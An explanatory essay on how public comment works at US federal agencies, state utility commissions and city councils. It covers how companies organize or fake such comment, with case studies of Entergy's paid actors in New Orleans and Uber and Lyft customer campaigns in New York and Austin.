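# How companies organize public comment on ride-hailing, self-driving cars and AI

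## How public comment works in federal agencies, state commissions and city councils

Public comment is the stage of a government decision when officials invite people outside government to say what they think of it. In the United States, federal agencies, state commissions and city councils all take public comment, each under its own rules. Companies selling new technologies such as ride-hailing, self-driving cars and AI comment at all three levels, and they often get other people to comment too.

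Organized comment is much older than these companies. When the Clinton administration tightened its limits on soot and smog, the Sierra Club displayed wheelbarrows of comment cards at a press conference before delivering them. The Forest Service received nearly a million postcards in the early years of its Roadless Rule on national forests. In Grist's *The public comment process is where bureaucracy and democracy get a room*, Robert Dow, a program analyst at the agency, recalled form letters from 22 organizations accumulating there.

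A form letter is a message that an organizer drafts for many people to send, with or without their own edits. Industry associations, labor unions and conservation groups use form letters. The effect of sending many copies depends on who has to read them and what the law requires those readers to do.

### Federal rulemaking, step by step

Congress tends to write statutes in broad terms and leave agencies to write the binding rules. Agencies propose about 3,700 rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (Bagdoyan 2020), testimony to a House subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Most of these rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (now 5 U.S.C. § 553).

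A federal agency begins by publishing a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. It has to name the legal authority it is relying on and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it has also had to link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. These requirements don't apply to military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, general statements of policy, or interpretations of existing rules. An agency can therefore publish guidance on how it interprets an existing rule in light of AI without first seeking public comment.

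The agency also opens a docket, the official file of the proceeding, which holds the proposal, supporting documents and public comments. Most dockets are on a shared website, Regulations.gov, but some agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), run their own systems. Dockets vary widely in size. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments that 44 agencies received between 2016 and 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of them, while the National Institutes of Health received 18 comments.

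Section 553 lets anyone submit written "data, views, or arguments" during the comment period. The agency may also hold a hearing, but usually doesn't have to. The section sets no minimum length for the period, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.

After receiving comments, the agency must, under section 553, consider the relevant material and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. The section does not require the agency to respond to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that judges added that requirement. From the 1960s and 1970s on, they treated silence on an important objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court stated the requirement more directly, as a procedural duty to consider and respond to significant comments.

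To count as "significant", a comment must usually be relevant and raise a point that would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure or purely speculative, or whose point is buried deep in a long filing. Beyond that, judges disagree. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same letter, in which a New York conservancy warned the Treasury that one provision of a tax regulation might discourage people from donating land for conservation. One court held that the Treasury's answer was too cursory, while the other held that the letter was too vague to need an answer.

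Agencies also differ in how often they respond to comments. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and used language models to match each group to the agencies' published replies. The share of groups that received a response ranged from about 27% to 87% across agencies. An agency with a low share hasn't necessarily broken the law, since many comments raise nothing that calls for an answer.

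The agency then issues the final rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect, and anyone with standing to sue can ask a court to review it. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a Supreme Court case, shows that failing to answer one point raised in comments can put a rule at risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states, with controls set at the most cost-effective level assuming all 23 took part. Commenters warned that the cost-effectiveness calculation might change if some states dropped out. The EPA added a clause keeping the plan in force for the remaining states but did not address cost-effectiveness. Litigation then removed 12 states that accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan targeted. Five justices suspended the rule for the challengers because they thought the EPA had probably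 failed to give a reasoned answer to the commenters' concern.

Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, argued that only one comment in a large set had raised the objection, and ambiguously at best. If she was right, one passage in one filing was enough to halt a national rule. The case arose under the Clean Air Act's own standard of review, but Levin thinks the reasoning readily extends to the general duty.

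An agency may adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposed, or drop one that nearly every commenter liked, because comments are not votes. It must only give reasons that stand up in court. The government advises the public in the *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov that "a single, well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters." Agencies routinely write one reply to any number of identical letters, and some post only one copy. Bagdoyan found that the Securities and Exchange Commission displays a single example of each set of duplicates with a count beside it, so a person who signed the letter may never find their own copy in the docket.

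Officials may still consider the size of a comment campaign, but no law requires them to. The same checklist says that public support or opposition "may help guide important public policies". The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, gave agencies detailed advice on handling mass comments in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). It expressly declined to address what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments.

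### Requests for information

Much federal consultation on AI happens without a proposed rule. In a request for information (RFI), an agency asks for views before it proposes a rule, or without planning to propose one. An RFI therefore produces no final rule that the agency must explain, or that a court could strike down because the agency did not answer a comment.

In September 2025 the White House published the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. The office said that it would not reply to individual submissions or consider any from minors, and that submissions would not commit the office to anything. Three months later the Department of Health and Human Services asked in the Federal Register (2025) how it could speed up the use of AI in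 clinical care, and it received 7,330 comments. The department promised to consider every comment that arrived on time but said it could not acknowledge or answer comments individually. Section 553 did not require that promise, because its duties apply to rules.

The wording of the question matters more in these two requests than in a rulemaking. Both were for ideas on how to remove obstacles to AI. People who wanted tighter rules could still comment, but they had to argue against the premise and could not sue if the agency ignored them.

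Companies answer requests for information (RFIs) anyway because an agency is easier to influence before it has drafted a proposal than when it is defending one. If a proposal does follow, a new comment period opens, and a commenter who wants a reply is better off filing again.

### State utility commissions

State utility commissions set rates and rules for services such as electricity and water. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some. California's commission also licenses ride-hailing companies and robotaxi passenger services, which is why so much of the organized comment on both has been sent there.

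A commission of this kind hears from both parties and the general public. A *party* is a person or organization with formal standing in the case. In California, parties can file opening and reply comments and comment on the draft decision. If the commission holds evidentiary hearings, they can also present expert witnesses and question the other side's. They can ask for a rehearing and then go to court. Everyone else can leave a written comment on the docket's web page or make a short statement at a public hearing or before a vote, as hundreds of people set out to do over robotaxis in August 2023.

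The commission must therefore address the parties' arguments well enough for its decision to survive review, while the public's relevant written comments are to be summarized in the final decision under its Rule 1.18. That summary can cover hundreds of messages in a few lines. Other states have their own procedures. The 2010 model act on state administrative procedure, which Levin cites, would require agencies that adopt rules to explain why they rejected "substantial arguments" in testimony and comments, but it has no force in a state until the legislature adopts it.

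### City councils

City council members are politicians who make decisions in public, often with the people who want something from them in the room. Speakers usually get one to three minutes each, and less when the line is long. In California, the Brown Act, the state's open-meetings law for local government, guarantees members of the public, including people who live outside the city, a chance to address the council on any agenda item before or while the council considers it. The law also lets the council set reasonable time limits.

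A city council owes speakers very little beyond a chance to speak. Members need not reply, and when they pass an ordinance they generally need not explain why they rejected an argument. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives people no right to make policymakers listen or respond. The main exception is a decision on a particular case, such as a building permit, where a council acts more like a court and must base its decision on evidence.

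Council members can see how many people are in the room and how many are wearing the same T-shirt, and they can ask how many speakers live in their district.

### Names, sponsors and lobbying registers

These venues rarely check who a commenter is. Bagdoyan reported that all ten agencies his office studied accepted anonymous comments in practice. The website would accept a form filled in as "Anonymous Anonymous" or with a single letter in each required box. Agencies have no duty to verify names. Regulations.gov has technology to check that a commenter is human, which the Administrative Conference distinguishes from verifying the commenter's identity. The site also has a channel for organizations to submit comments in bulk.

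The Government Accountability Office surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Depending on the agency, 5% to 30% said they had not made the comment, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so the office could not survey the people named on them.

Local rules can be even looser. California's Brown Act bars city councils from requiring people to give their names to attend a meeting.

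People who comment under their real names may still be reading a statement that a company wrote. Section 553 does not require them to disclose this, and city councils seldom ask. California's utility commission requires anyone who seeks party status by motion to disclose on whose behalf they appear, but it has no matching rule for members of the public who get a minute to speak.

A company can spend heavily on prompting its customers to write to an agency without having to disclose the cost in any federal lobbying report. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) contrasts lobbying, where groups spend heavily to gain access to lawmakers, with rulemaking, which has a formal public channel open to anybody. Federal disclosure law follows roughly the same line. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people whom a client pays to contact certain officials directly.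 It excludes written comments filed in a public proceeding and "grassroots" lobbying, in which an organization urges the public to contact officials. In 2007 the Senate considered making firms that run paid grassroots campaigns register, but struck the provision from the bill.

Some states and cities have stricter disclosure rules for grassroots campaigns. Washington State requires sponsors who spend above a threshold to register and report. San Francisco voters approved a similar measure in 2015 for anyone who spends $2,500 or more in a month urging others to lobby city officials. A company can therefore have to disclose a campaign in one place but not a similar campaign in another.

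### A thousand messages, two readers

Suppose a company gets 1,000 customers to send the same message saying its service gets them home safely after a late shift.

A lawyer at a federal agency would probably start by grouping the duplicates. The lawyer would then check whether the message contains a claim that, if true, would require a change in the rule. It may contain one, about late-night transport, which needs one answer. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, says in PEER's *Public Comments* that in environmental reviews an agency has to address each issue in a letter that raises five, but doesn't have to write a hundred replies to a hundred letters on one issue. The Sierra Club's *Public Comments* says that form letters submitted in one big file count as one comment, while those emailed individually are counted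 separately.

The same lawyer will read the company's own filing far more carefully, because the company's attorneys will cite it if they sue. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) argues that this habit comes from the courts. Because judges mainly fault agencies for ignoring technical and legal arguments, agencies focus on the people who can make them and pay less attention to accounts of how a rule would affect someone's life. The paper examined five energy and environmental proposals and found that individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent huge filings that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Holm and Goodwin both work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, and five proposals in one field are a small sample, but the incentive they describe follows directly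 from the duty to respond.

A council member sees the 1,000 messages as coming from 1,000 people, some of whom vote. Repetition is less of a problem here because nobody has to extract a legal argument from the messages. The member wants to know whether the senders live in the district and care enough to remember the issue at the next election. A message sent with two taps on a phone is weak evidence of this, and a hundred people spending a weekday afternoon waiting to speak is better evidence, unless somebody paid them to attend.

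This kind of counting can affect federal agencies too. Their heads are mostly political appointees who answer to a president and to committees of Congress, and those politicians read the news. The Sierra Club's wheelbarrows make sense mainly as a picture for people other than the EPA's lawyers, who would get the cards anyway.

| Venue | Who decides | What the decider owes the commenter | What anyone verifies |
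|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rulemaking | Agency head or commissioners, mostly appointed | Consideration, and an answer to significant comments | At most that the sender is human |
| Federal RFI | The agency, if it decides anything | No reply; some agencies promise to consider comments | At most that the sender is human |
| State utility commission (California) | Appointed commissioners | To parties, a decision that deals with their arguments; to the public, a summary of relevant written comments | Parties by motion must disclose whom they represent; little or nothing for the public |
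| City council | Elected members | A turn to speak, usually with no reply | Usually nothing |

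## What counts as astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting sponsored support as spontaneous or independent, either by hiding the sponsor or by inventing the supporters. Organizing people to comment is a different and much more ordinary activity. The Sierra Club, for example, made its role clear when it displayed its wheelbarrows of cards on soot and smog at a press conference.

The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) credits it to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas. In 1985 Bentsen received a great many cards and letters promoting the insurance industry's interests, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf.

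Some writers use the word more broadly. In a 2015 op-ed, Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described astroturf as participation that looks grassroots but is orchestrated for a wealthy patron. He thought Uber's app-based campaign that year against a proposed cap on vehicles in New York blurred the line between grassroots and astroturf. But Uber ran that campaign under its own name. If orchestration for a company's benefit were enough, every company that asked its customers for help would be astroturfing, and the word would no longer imply dishonesty. The narrower definition doesn't settle how much weight an honest campaign deserves.

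### The firms that sell participation

Companies can buy this kind of organizing from specialists. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), Walker used interviews, surveys and public records to study consulting firms that get members of the public to support a client's cause. The industry formed largely in the 1970s and 1980s, as advocacy groups multiplied and companies became more active in politics. In an earlier research project, McCarthy and Walker listed petitioning, direct mail and community organizing among its services. Walker found that individual corporations are the consultants' largest source of revenue and their most common type of client. Some advocacy groups also hire them, although these groups are usually much better than companies at mobilizing people themselves.

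Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of Davies Communications on how the firm produced letters. Its staff phoned people and asked whether they would write one. If someone agreed but had no time, the caller offered to put a writer on the line. The firm then copied the letter out by hand, on "little kitty cat stationery" for an elderly woman, and varied the stamps and envelopes so that the letters seemed to come from unconnected people. These people may all have agreed with their letters, but the firm hid its part in producing them.

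Walker has estimated that 40% of Fortune 500 companies have used consultants of this kind at some point, according to the news site Splinter. Much of what these firms sell is ordinary organizing, so the figure isn't a rate of deception. It also doesn't show that the services work, since Walker points out that organizations often keep up practices whose effect nobody has established. He found that sponsored campaigns often fail when they hide the sponsor or have no partners with their own stake in the issue. One of his examples is Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group whose lack of openness led to its collapse.

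### Five questions to put to a comment

A comment can give an official a fact or an argument, and it can be evidence of what people want and how much they care. Deception mostly damages its value as evidence of opinion. A forged letter may still contain a correct calculation, and an agency's lawyer would want to check that calculation no matter who sent the letter. Five questions help to assess a comment's value beyond the facts and arguments it contains.

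1. Is the named person real? If not, the comment is no evidence of public opinion, and any personal experience in it is fiction.
2. Did they agree to it? A comment filed under the name of someone who did not write or approve it is malattributed, and it may count that person in favor of something they oppose. The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018), an investigation by a New Orleans news site, gives an example from 2009. A subcontractor working on a coal industry campaign sent members of Congress fraudulent letters against a climate bill, supposedly from groups representing minorities and older people.
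3. Do they hold the view? People can agree to read out a speech without believing it or knowing anything about the subject. An official then learns only that somebody was willing to read it.
4. Is the sponsor visible to the decision-maker? If not, the official can't allow for the sponsor's interest, and may take fifty letters from one campaign for fifty separate decisions to write. The letters may still show what the senders think, but they are a poor guide to how many people would have written unprompted.
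5. Was anything offered in return? A reward need not make the view insincere. It does make it harder to judge how strongly the person holds it, because the trouble they took may reflect the reward.

A sponsor is astroturfing if it invents supporters, uses real people's names without permission, or has people express views they don't hold. It is also astroturfing if the people are sincere but it hides its own role. Paying someone to speak is not astroturfing in itself, since a paid expert witness who names the client deceives no one.

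A campaign can disclose its sponsor and still misrepresent its support. The American Beverage Association openly sponsored a coalition against soda taxes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Good Authority's *How business funded the anti soda tax coalition*. But ABC's *Nightline* found evidence of someone recruiting paid protesters on Craigslist, and many local businesses did not know the coalition had listed them as supporters.

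### Four hard cases

| Case | Real? | Agreed? | Holds the view? | Sponsor visible? | Reward? | Astroturfing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere customer sends an unedited form letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | No, unless the organizer disguises its role |
| Sincere speaker accepts a perk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Only if the sponsor hides |
| Real charity doesn't know who is paying | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Funding | Yes, by the payer |
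| Actor delivers a speech for cash | Yes | Yes | No, or nobody knows | No | Cash | Yes |

The unedited form letter is the easiest of these to defend. The customer uses someone else's words, as people do when they sign a petition, and the official can tell from the identical text that somebody organized the letters. Such a letter is weak evidence of strong feeling, but it isn't deceptive. A company that has each letter reworded and printed on different stationery to conceal the campaign is astroturfing, even though the customers are just as sincere.

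A supporter with a financial interest can still be genuine. Eric Meyerson rented out a cottage at his San Francisco home through Airbnb for about $15,000 a year. In 2015 he campaigned against Proposition F, a ballot measure that would have limited such rentals to 75 days a year. He joined a group of hosts who worked independently of Airbnb, and wrote an essay that more than 100,000 people read. Airbnb spent nearly $9 million opposing the measure and later featured his essay in slides about the victory. "We were doing it for ourselves," Meyerson told Splinter. An official who knew he rented out the cottage could take that into account when weighing his opinion.

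Perks are harder to judge. A free ride to City Hall may be the only way someone without a car can speak, and it gives them no reason to change their mind. In 2018 the New Orleans City Council decided to ask speakers about compensation, after learning that contractors for the local power company had paid people to testify. It counted meals, rides and a day off work as well as money, according to The Lens' *After astroturfing campaign, speakers at council meetings must disclose any compensation* (2018). Bruce Hamilton of the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana objected that civil rights groups have traditionally given people rides to help them comment, and that disclosure rules could discourage speech. Council members agreed that carpooling is very different from cash, but they wanted to know about both so that each member could judge. They said paid speakers could still speak.

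New Orleans City Council's *City Council Revises Public Comment Cards* (2018) describes a new comment card with one check-box for any type of compensation. A council member could not tell from a ticked box whether the speaker had received a seat in a van or $200. Of the perks on the council's list, a day off work probably deserves the most suspicion when the employer is also the sponsor, because an employee may find it awkward to refuse.

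A company can use a charity to deceive officials without the charity knowing. Suppose a charity for older people sincerely opposes a limit on drug prices, and a consultant pays for its campaign without mentioning that the money comes from a drug company. The charity has told no lies, but an official will still give its views the extra credit due to an independent group, which is why the drug company paid for the campaign.

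Lyon and Maxwell describe a similar arrangement involving the Consumer Alliance, a Michigan nonprofit that opposed laws to lower drug prices for people on low incomes. A public relations firm funded by the drug industry's trade association collected signatures on the Alliance's letterhead, so people who received the request saw the name of a consumer group.

### The paid speakers of New Orleans

The clearest US case of bought testimony before a city council concerns a gas-fired power plant in New Orleans. Entergy New Orleans supplies the city's electricity, and the City Council regulates the company. In 2016 Entergy applied to build the plant in the eastern part of the city, but it withdrew the application when forecasts of demand fell. It applied again in July 2017, for a plant costing $210 million. This time it argued that the city needed the plant in case transmission lines failed. Opponents,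 including the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, replied that upgrading the lines would cost far less.

Entergy had trouble finding supporters. The Lens' *Entergy investigators* reports the findings of an investigation the council later commissioned. In 2016 Entergy and its contractors were writing speeches for particular types of resident before they had found anyone to deliver them. One speech was for "a single mother of three" who wasn't worried about her bill or the environment. A public affairs manager told the investigators that staff had talked to everyone they could, but "most people didn't want to come."

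In August 2017 Entergy turned to the Hawthorn Group, a Virginia public relations firm. Hawthorn proposed setting up an advocacy organization as part of a campaign costing up to $663,000. It then suggested a larger one with two linked groups, one of thousands of online supporters and the other of prominent locals. Entergy decided against these plans. It wanted a crowd in time for a council committee's public hearing on October 16. Hawthorn hired Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company that supplies people for protests and public meetings, and told it not to disclose the client.

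Two weeks before the hearing, Entergy's chief executive, Charles Rice, asked how many people Hawthorn had found. His communications manager said 50, plus 10 speakers. "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay," he texted back. Hawthorn raised the order to 75 people and 10 speakers, for about $29,000.

Recruiters advertised the work on Facebook, and word spread among local film actors. The Lens' *Actors were paid to support Entergy's power plant*, published in May 2018, reports that participants earned $60 for attending and $200 for giving a speech. Would-be speakers auditioned by video and chose from more than 30 talking points, and a recruiter worked their choices into a speech. The recruiters asked participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. The participants came early, in orange T-shirts, and filled the chamber, so residents who arrived later could not get in.

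The council received 99 speaker cards that evening, of which 47 were for the plant, 32 were against it and 20 had no stated position. If all ten hired speakers filled in cards for the plant, they increased its lead from five cards to fifteen.

Hawthorn had told Entergy that the recruits would be "real supporters", and some may have been. Adam Swart, the head of Crowds on Demand, later argued that his company pays people to turn up and stay on message, and that they can still support the cause. Keith Keough, one of the recruits, had thought he was going to shoot a commercial, and told The Lens, "I'm not political."

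Keough was also the reason the scheme came out. Danil Faust, who was running for the state legislature, saw him in an orange shirt at the October hearing, and Keough put a finger to his lips. Faust got the story from him and tweeted about it within a week. Entergy's communications manager forwarded the tweets to Hawthorn but, as far as the documents show, never asked whether the claim was true. Entergy then hired Hawthorn to supply another 30 supporters and 10 speakers for a committee vote in February 2018, bringing the total bill for the two meetings to about $55,000. The manager had received three such allegations by the time the full council approved the plant in March by six votes to one.

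After The Lens published its story, Entergy said Hawthorn had brought in Crowds on Demand without its knowledge. Hawthorn said it had never authorized payments, and Swart disavowed his recruiters' emphasis on money. According to The Loyola Maroon's *Investigation sheds light on possible Entergy dishonesty*, Entergy also produced letters in which Hawthorn assured it that nobody had received money, and complained that the investigators had left the letters out of their report.

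The investigators concluded in October 2018 that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments. They did not conclude that executives knew. But Entergy's own staff could not find volunteers, and the company then ordered 75 people at two weeks' notice, so it had good reason to ask where they were coming from.

Entergy's defense also covers only the payments. In August 2017 the company and Hawthorn were already discussing "cut-outs", which Hawthorn's chairman told the investigators were front groups that would conceal Entergy's involvement. Hiding Entergy's part in bringing the speakers there would still have been astroturfing if every one of them had been a sincere volunteer.

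The council proposed a $5 million fine, which New Orleans City Council's *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy* (2018) calls its largest single penalty ever. It approved the fine unanimously in February 2019. The same vote blocked resolutions to withdraw approval for the plant, according to The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019). Opponents at the meeting complained that some council members had received money from Entergy. The Lens found that most of the council had at some time worked for the company or taken donations from its political committee.

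The fine was about 90 times what Entergy had paid for the crowds, but less than a quarter of the $23 million profit The Lens calculated the company would make on the plant.

A judge initially sided with opponents, ruling that the paid actors had tainted the process and voiding the council's approval of the Entergy plant, according to The Lens' *Judge signs order voiding City Council Entergy plant votes*. In February 2020 an appeals court agreed that the council had broken the law on public access at the committee meeting but reinstated the approval, according to Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Follow the Lawsuit*.

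It is unclear whether the actors changed the decision. Susan Guidry, the only council member to vote against the plant, thought they had a "phenomenal impact on public opinion." But one recruiter had told an actor that the council already supported the plant. Opponents dominated the final meeting, where no orange shirts were seen, and the council still approved the plant.

The Lens found no law against paying people to testify. The council could fine Entergy because it regulates the company. Most city councils probably could not fine a software company for doing the same thing.

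### Why a company would pay in secret

Lyon and Maxwell's model explains what a company gains by secretly paying for another group's lobbying. In the model, a council must decide how strict a permit to give a project without knowing how much harm the project will do. It can't learn this from the company, which would ask for a lax permit in any case. A local group sympathetic to the company knows how harmful the project is, but lobbying takes time and money. The group will lobby when the harm is low, because a strict permit would then be a bad mistake, but not when the harm is high. The council can therefore judge how harmful the project is by whether the group lobbies.

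As an example that fits the model, suppose the right strictness for a permit is 2 if the project's harm is low and 4 if it is high, and that the two are equally likely. The group always wants a permit one point laxer than the council does, so it wants 1 if harm is low and 3 if it is high. The group's loss is the square of the difference between the permit's strictness and the strictness it wants, plus 3 if it lobbies. The company's cost is the square of the permit's strictness.

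- If harm is low, lobbying gets the group a permit of 2 instead of 4. Its loss from the permit falls from 9 to 1, which is well worth the 3 it spends.
- If harm is high, the group wants 3. Permits of 2 and 4 are equally far from that, so it saves its money and stays home.

The council sets 2 when the group appears and 4 when it doesn't, and it is right both times.

Now suppose harm is high and the company knows it. A permit of 4 will cost the company 16, while a permit of 2 would cost it 4. If the company covers the group's lobbying cost of 3 and the council suspects nothing, the company gains 9 overall. The payment has to be secret, because a council that saw it would realize the group would not have come on its own.

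Councils suspect that the company may be paying the group. If investigating every group costs too much, the council will set an intermediate permit of 3 whenever this group appears, and 4 if it stays away. The company still gains by paying the group when harm is high. Its cost falls from 16 to 9, and it need only pay the group 2, since a permit of 3 is exactly what the group wants. The suspicion hurts the company when harm is low, because the council no longer believes the group's honest lobbying and sets 3 instead of 2.

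Disclosure removes the company's gain if the council learns of the payment before it decides. The council would then set 4, and the company would have wasted its money. The company therefore doesn't pay, and the council can again trust what it sees. Disclosure after the vote, as in New Orleans, does not have this effect unless the council is willing to reopen the decision.

The model assumes that the council wants the right answer and that the group knows how harmful the project is. The New Orleans actors didn't know this. The reasoning about effort still applies, because the residents whom Entergy's staff approached mostly didn't want to give up their time for the plant. The council could have learned something about the level of support from their absence, which the hired crowd concealed.

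Open payments are harder to deal with. In a "bear hug", Lyon and Maxwell's term, a company publicly pays a group either to lobby in every case or never to lobby, before the company knows how much harm the project will do. The council can see the payment but learns nothing about the harm from what the group does, so it sets 3. The company then faces a certain cost of 9 instead of an even chance of 4 or 16, which averages 10. The deal can fail if the harm turns out to be low and both sides would rather cancel it.

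Entergy also tried a more open approach in October 2017, when its staff planned a letter that mentioned the company's millions of dollars in donations and asked nonprofits it funded for help. If the council had known that Entergy funded a group, it could have taken that into account, but it still couldn't have known what the group would have said without the money.

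## Customers as petitioners in the ride-hailing fights

Entergy had to hire a crowd because few people in New Orleans would spend an evening supporting a power plant. Uber and Lyft, whose phone apps connect passengers with private drivers, could find supporters more easily. By the mid-2010s they had many customers who would have been annoyed to lose the service, and the companies could contact them directly.

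The ride-hailing companies also had good reason to ask for help. City and state governments decided how many taxis could operate, what they could charge and where they could pick people up. The companies usually started operating in a city without asking permission, and told officials that taxi rules did not apply to technology companies. Taxi drivers protested, and many cities took their side. Between 2009 and 2019, 64 cities enacted 130 bans on ride-hailing (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025, *By the People and for the People*).

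User mobilization, in which a company uses its own customers or workers to press officials, is older than the smartphone. Wen and colleagues mention early American banks that issued illegal currencies during financial crises and got their depositors to endorse them. An app removes most of the work of mobilizing users.

### From the app to the official's inbox

The company already has a contact list. According to an article from Columbia Business School, people give a platform their name, location and other details when they sign up, whereas many older companies with just as many customers don't know who or where those customers are. The company can also choose whom to ask. When Portland, Oregon, would not let Uber carry passengers, Uber operated there as a delivery company and gave away ice cream. Walker writes that it then used the delivery data to recruit the recipients as lobbyists.

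Next the company prompts customers to act, either by email or in the app while they are trying to get a ride. It tells them that a proposal threatens the service and gives them a button to press. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has since sent similar emails to residents.

The button leads to a petition page with a message already written. One Uber message from 2016 began "As one of your constituents, I urge you to pass legislation" supporting ride-hailing in the state. It also included a complaint that the companies faced over 20 times the insurance requirement for taxis. A customer who only wanted the service to stay legal was therefore also asking for lighter insurance rules. Customers could personalize the message in 54% of the campaigns that Wen and colleagues examined, and could only send the company's text in the rest.

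The software then uses the customer's location to work out which official should get the message, so legislators receive mail from actual constituents. Most people would otherwise have to look up their state legislator.

If there is a rally, a ride-hailing company can offer free rides to it. Finally, the company gives reporters a number of emails or signatures, which outsiders can seldom check. In St. Louis in 2015, Uber delivered eight boxes to regulators that supposedly held petitions but contained only water bottles, according to Edelman's *Teen Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process*, a critical article about a later Uber campaign. People who sign on a phone don't produce any paper, so the bottles don't prove that Uber invented the signatures, but they do show that a stack of boxes is poor evidence of how many people signed.

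### New York, 2015 and 2018

New York City limited the number of yellow taxis but not of other for-hire cars. Uber arrived in May 2011, used licensed drivers and mostly kept to the rules. By 2015 the city had 25,000 new for-hire cars, 20,000 of them Uber's, as Valdez recounts in *The politics of Uber* (2023). Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration and the City Council proposed a cap.

Uber offered customers free rides to a rally at City Hall on June 30. In July it added a "de Blasio's Uber" view to the app. Customers who selected it saw very long waits or the words "NO CARS — SEE WHY", with a link to a petition against the cap. The view was a political advertisement in the format customers used to find real cars. The cap would have limited how many cars could join the fleet, so an empty map showed at best a guess about the distant future.

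The mayor and council received 17,000 emails opposing the plan. Later in July the city and Uber agreed to put off a decision until after a traffic study. Walker had no doubt that Uber had won.

It is harder to tell how much the emails contributed. Uber was also paying for television ads, robocalls, mass mailings and celebrity endorsements, and David Plouffe, a former strategist for President Obama, was on its board. Civil rights organizations also took Uber's side, because its drivers had to accept most requests without knowing who the passenger was or where the trip would end. Yellow taxis rarely took passengers outside Manhattan, which Valdez attributes partly to thin demand and partly to class and racial bias. De Blasio had won office on a promise to reduce inequality, so he probably found these groups' objections harder to dismiss than form letters.

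Three years later Uber lost in New York, even though it had far more customers by then. In July 2017 it was providing 289,000 trips a day in the city, against 277,000 for taxis. By February 2018 the city had about 100,000 for-hire vehicles, two-thirds of them Uber affiliates, and only 13,500 yellow taxis. That August the council capped for-hire vehicles for a year while the city studied the industry, and the city has since extended the cap. The city also set a minimum pay rate of about $17 an hour, an average raise of 22.5% for drivers. Uber had spent almost $1 million on lobbying against the measures.

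Valdez's explanation is that the city shifted the debate from traffic to drivers' pay. In 2015, Uber had argued that a cap would hurt the people who relied on it. In 2018, the city argued that the lack of rules was hurting some of those same people, the drivers. Riders' emails about waiting times were a good response to a proposal about traffic, but they didn't address drivers' pay.

### Austin, 2015 to 2017

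In Austin the main dispute was over whether Uber and Lyft drivers should have to pass fingerprint-based background checks, as cities typically require of taxi drivers. The city had let the companies operate under interim rules since 2014, and the council considered requiring the checks in 2015.

On October 6, the day before an Austin council committee was due to discuss ride-hailing, Uber emailed riders. Pagano (2015), in *Mobility Committee, meet Uber petition*, quotes the copy an Austin Monitor reporter received. Uber wrote that more than half a million people had opened the app in Austin, and that a plan by Council Member Ann Kitchen, the committee's chair, would "destroy ridesharing as we know it." By November Uber was also campaigning against Kitchen inside the app.

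Singling out Kitchen made political sense because it gave riders who had never heard of the committee someone to blame and showed her colleagues what might happen to them if they led the next proposal.

The council went ahead anyway. In December, after a five-hour debate, it settled on a compromise by Kitchen and Mayor Steve Adler. The city would offer drivers incentives, aiming to fingerprint 99% of them by February 2017, and would set no penalties for the time being. Uber and Lyft had both said they would leave if fingerprinting became mandatory.

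The companies then tried to bypass the council. They formed a political action committee, Ridesharing Works for Austin, with the technology trade association TechNet and two local groups, ATX Safer Streets and Austin Music People. If the committee collected 20,000 signatures from registered voters, the council would have to make the looser 2014 rules permanent or put the question to a public vote.

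Some of the petitioning happened inside the cars. Hoffberger (2016), in *Uber, Lyft Form PAC, Push Petition*, describes taking a Lyft from Austin's airport and hearing the driver's pitch before they had left the terminal. She kept two clipboards of petitions in the seat pocket. Her opening lines sounded scripted, but when he resisted, she conceded that fingerprinting didn't bother her, since she had already done it for her day job. She wanted no regulation at all. Hoffberger, who openly opposed the petition, predicted that it would succeed, partly because some riders would sign just to end the conversation.

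The campaign in Austin handed in about 65,000 signatures. The council declined to adopt the companies' rules, and the question went to the voters in May 2016 as Proposition 1. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on it, a very large sum for a city election, and lost by 56% to 44%. Fewer than 40,000 people voted for the proposition, far fewer than had signed the petition, so the petition was a poor predictor of the vote. Some signers were probably not registered in Austin, and many others evidently did not care enough to vote.

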